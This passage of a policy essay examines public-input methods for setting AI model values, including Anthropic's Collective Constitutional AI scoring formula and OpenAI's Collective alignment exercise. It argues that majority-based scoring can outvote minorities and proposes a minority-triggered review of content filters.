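Most users will probably never open a settings menu, so the provider's defaults still matter. Anthropic's policy brief *Collective Constitutional AI* acknowledges that a few developers primarily set the values of AI models and that the public has little chance to weigh in. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project tried to change this by having members of the public write the principles for a model. They used Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model to follow a written list of principles. The Collective Intelligence Project's *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* says they chose this method because a written list is easier for the public to understand and oversee.

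Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 American adults for *Collective Constitutional AI*. They balanced the sample by age, gender, income and region, but not by race or sexual orientation, and left out people who had never heard of generative AI. The participants wrote 1,127 statements about how a chatbot should behave and cast 38,252 votes on Polis, a website where people agree or disagree with one another's statements. The researchers kept 275 statements after removing duplicates, nonsense, hateful statements and requests that training couldn't meet, such as one for the AI to report illegal activity.

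Voting patterns divided the participants into two opinion groups. To stop the larger group from outvoting the smaller, the researchers scored each statement by multiplying the two groups' rates of agreement:

score = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees)

A statement scores 0.38 if 95% of one group and 40% of the other support it. Scores ranged from 0.04 to 0.96 and averaged 0.64, so some statements divided people sharply or had little support from anyone. The researchers kept statements scoring above about 0.72, a cut-off they chose so that the public list would contain 95 ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own list.

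This formula protects opinion groups, but a social minority can still be outvoted. Suppose there are 1,000 participants in two groups of 500, and 93 of them are LGBTQ, close to the 9.3% that Gallup found among American adults. All 93 are in group B and vote against a statement, while 95% of everyone else supports it. Agreement is 95% in group A and about 77% in group B, which gives a score of 0.73. The statement becomes a principle even though every LGBTQ participant rejected it. To prevent this, the researchers would have had to ask about sexual orientation and count LGBTQ people as a separate group, and then do the same for every other minority that might object.

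The formula also favours general statements. People who disagree completely about which things are racist could all support "The AI should not say racist or sexist things", one of the examples the researchers supplied to start the voting. Disputed rules tend to drop out, so the developer still has to decide those cases.

Huang and colleagues trained one model on principles chosen by the public and another on Anthropic's. The public's model showed less bias across nine social dimensions and did equally well on language and mathematics. On contentious subjects, it tended to reframe the issue positively instead of refusing. These differences show that the public's principles affected the model, but the researchers had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its principles, so they could not establish that the model did what the public wanted.

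For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked people about specific answers instead of general principles. About 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, ranked four possible replies to each of at least five prompts. One of OpenAI's reasoning models ranked the same replies according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with it about 80% of the time. If OpenAI compared the replies in pairs, random rankings would agree half the time, so 80% is less impressive than it sounds. OpenAI also notes that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced its rankings, so some of the agreement may not come from the Spec.

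The disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Users complain most often about refusals on some of these subjects, so a high average is weak evidence that people accept OpenAI's limits on them.

OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and its internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. The company didn't simply follow the participants because they had judged each reply in isolation, for instance weighing erotica without considering children's safety, and nobody had asked them about political persuasion on a large scale. But OpenAI also didn't show participants the final proposals to check that it had understood their views. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents this kind of exercise as a way to "help keep humanity in control of how AI is used",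 but in this one OpenAI treated the public's views as advice and kept control of the decisions.

The exercise also looked for preferences that participants shared, so a small group had little chance of changing a rule that others found acceptable. A much larger sample would at least show the group's views. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans, about 4,800 of whom would be LGBTQ at Gallup's rate, but the results it announced concern people's hopes and fears about AI, such as losing jobs, not what a model should refuse to write.

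### Dividing the decision

The four arrangements suit different decisions. An adult's private reading mainly affects that adult, so adult users should be able to set their own limits on explicit stories about invented people. Forum members share what they read, so they can write their own rule on slurs and change it when enough of them object. Fake nude pictures of real people need a rule that no user, deployer or forum can switch off.

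Providers will still write most definitions and defaults, because they train the models. They can sample public opinion to learn where a default differs from what most people want, but a vote is the wrong way to find out whether a filter mistreats a minority. A provider could promise to review a definition in public whenever its filter wrongly flags one group's harmless content at, say, twice the overall rate. A group of any size could trigger that review if there were enough examples to measure the rate reliably. People from the group would help label the examples, and where they disagreed, the provider would publish the split instead of settling it by majority vote.
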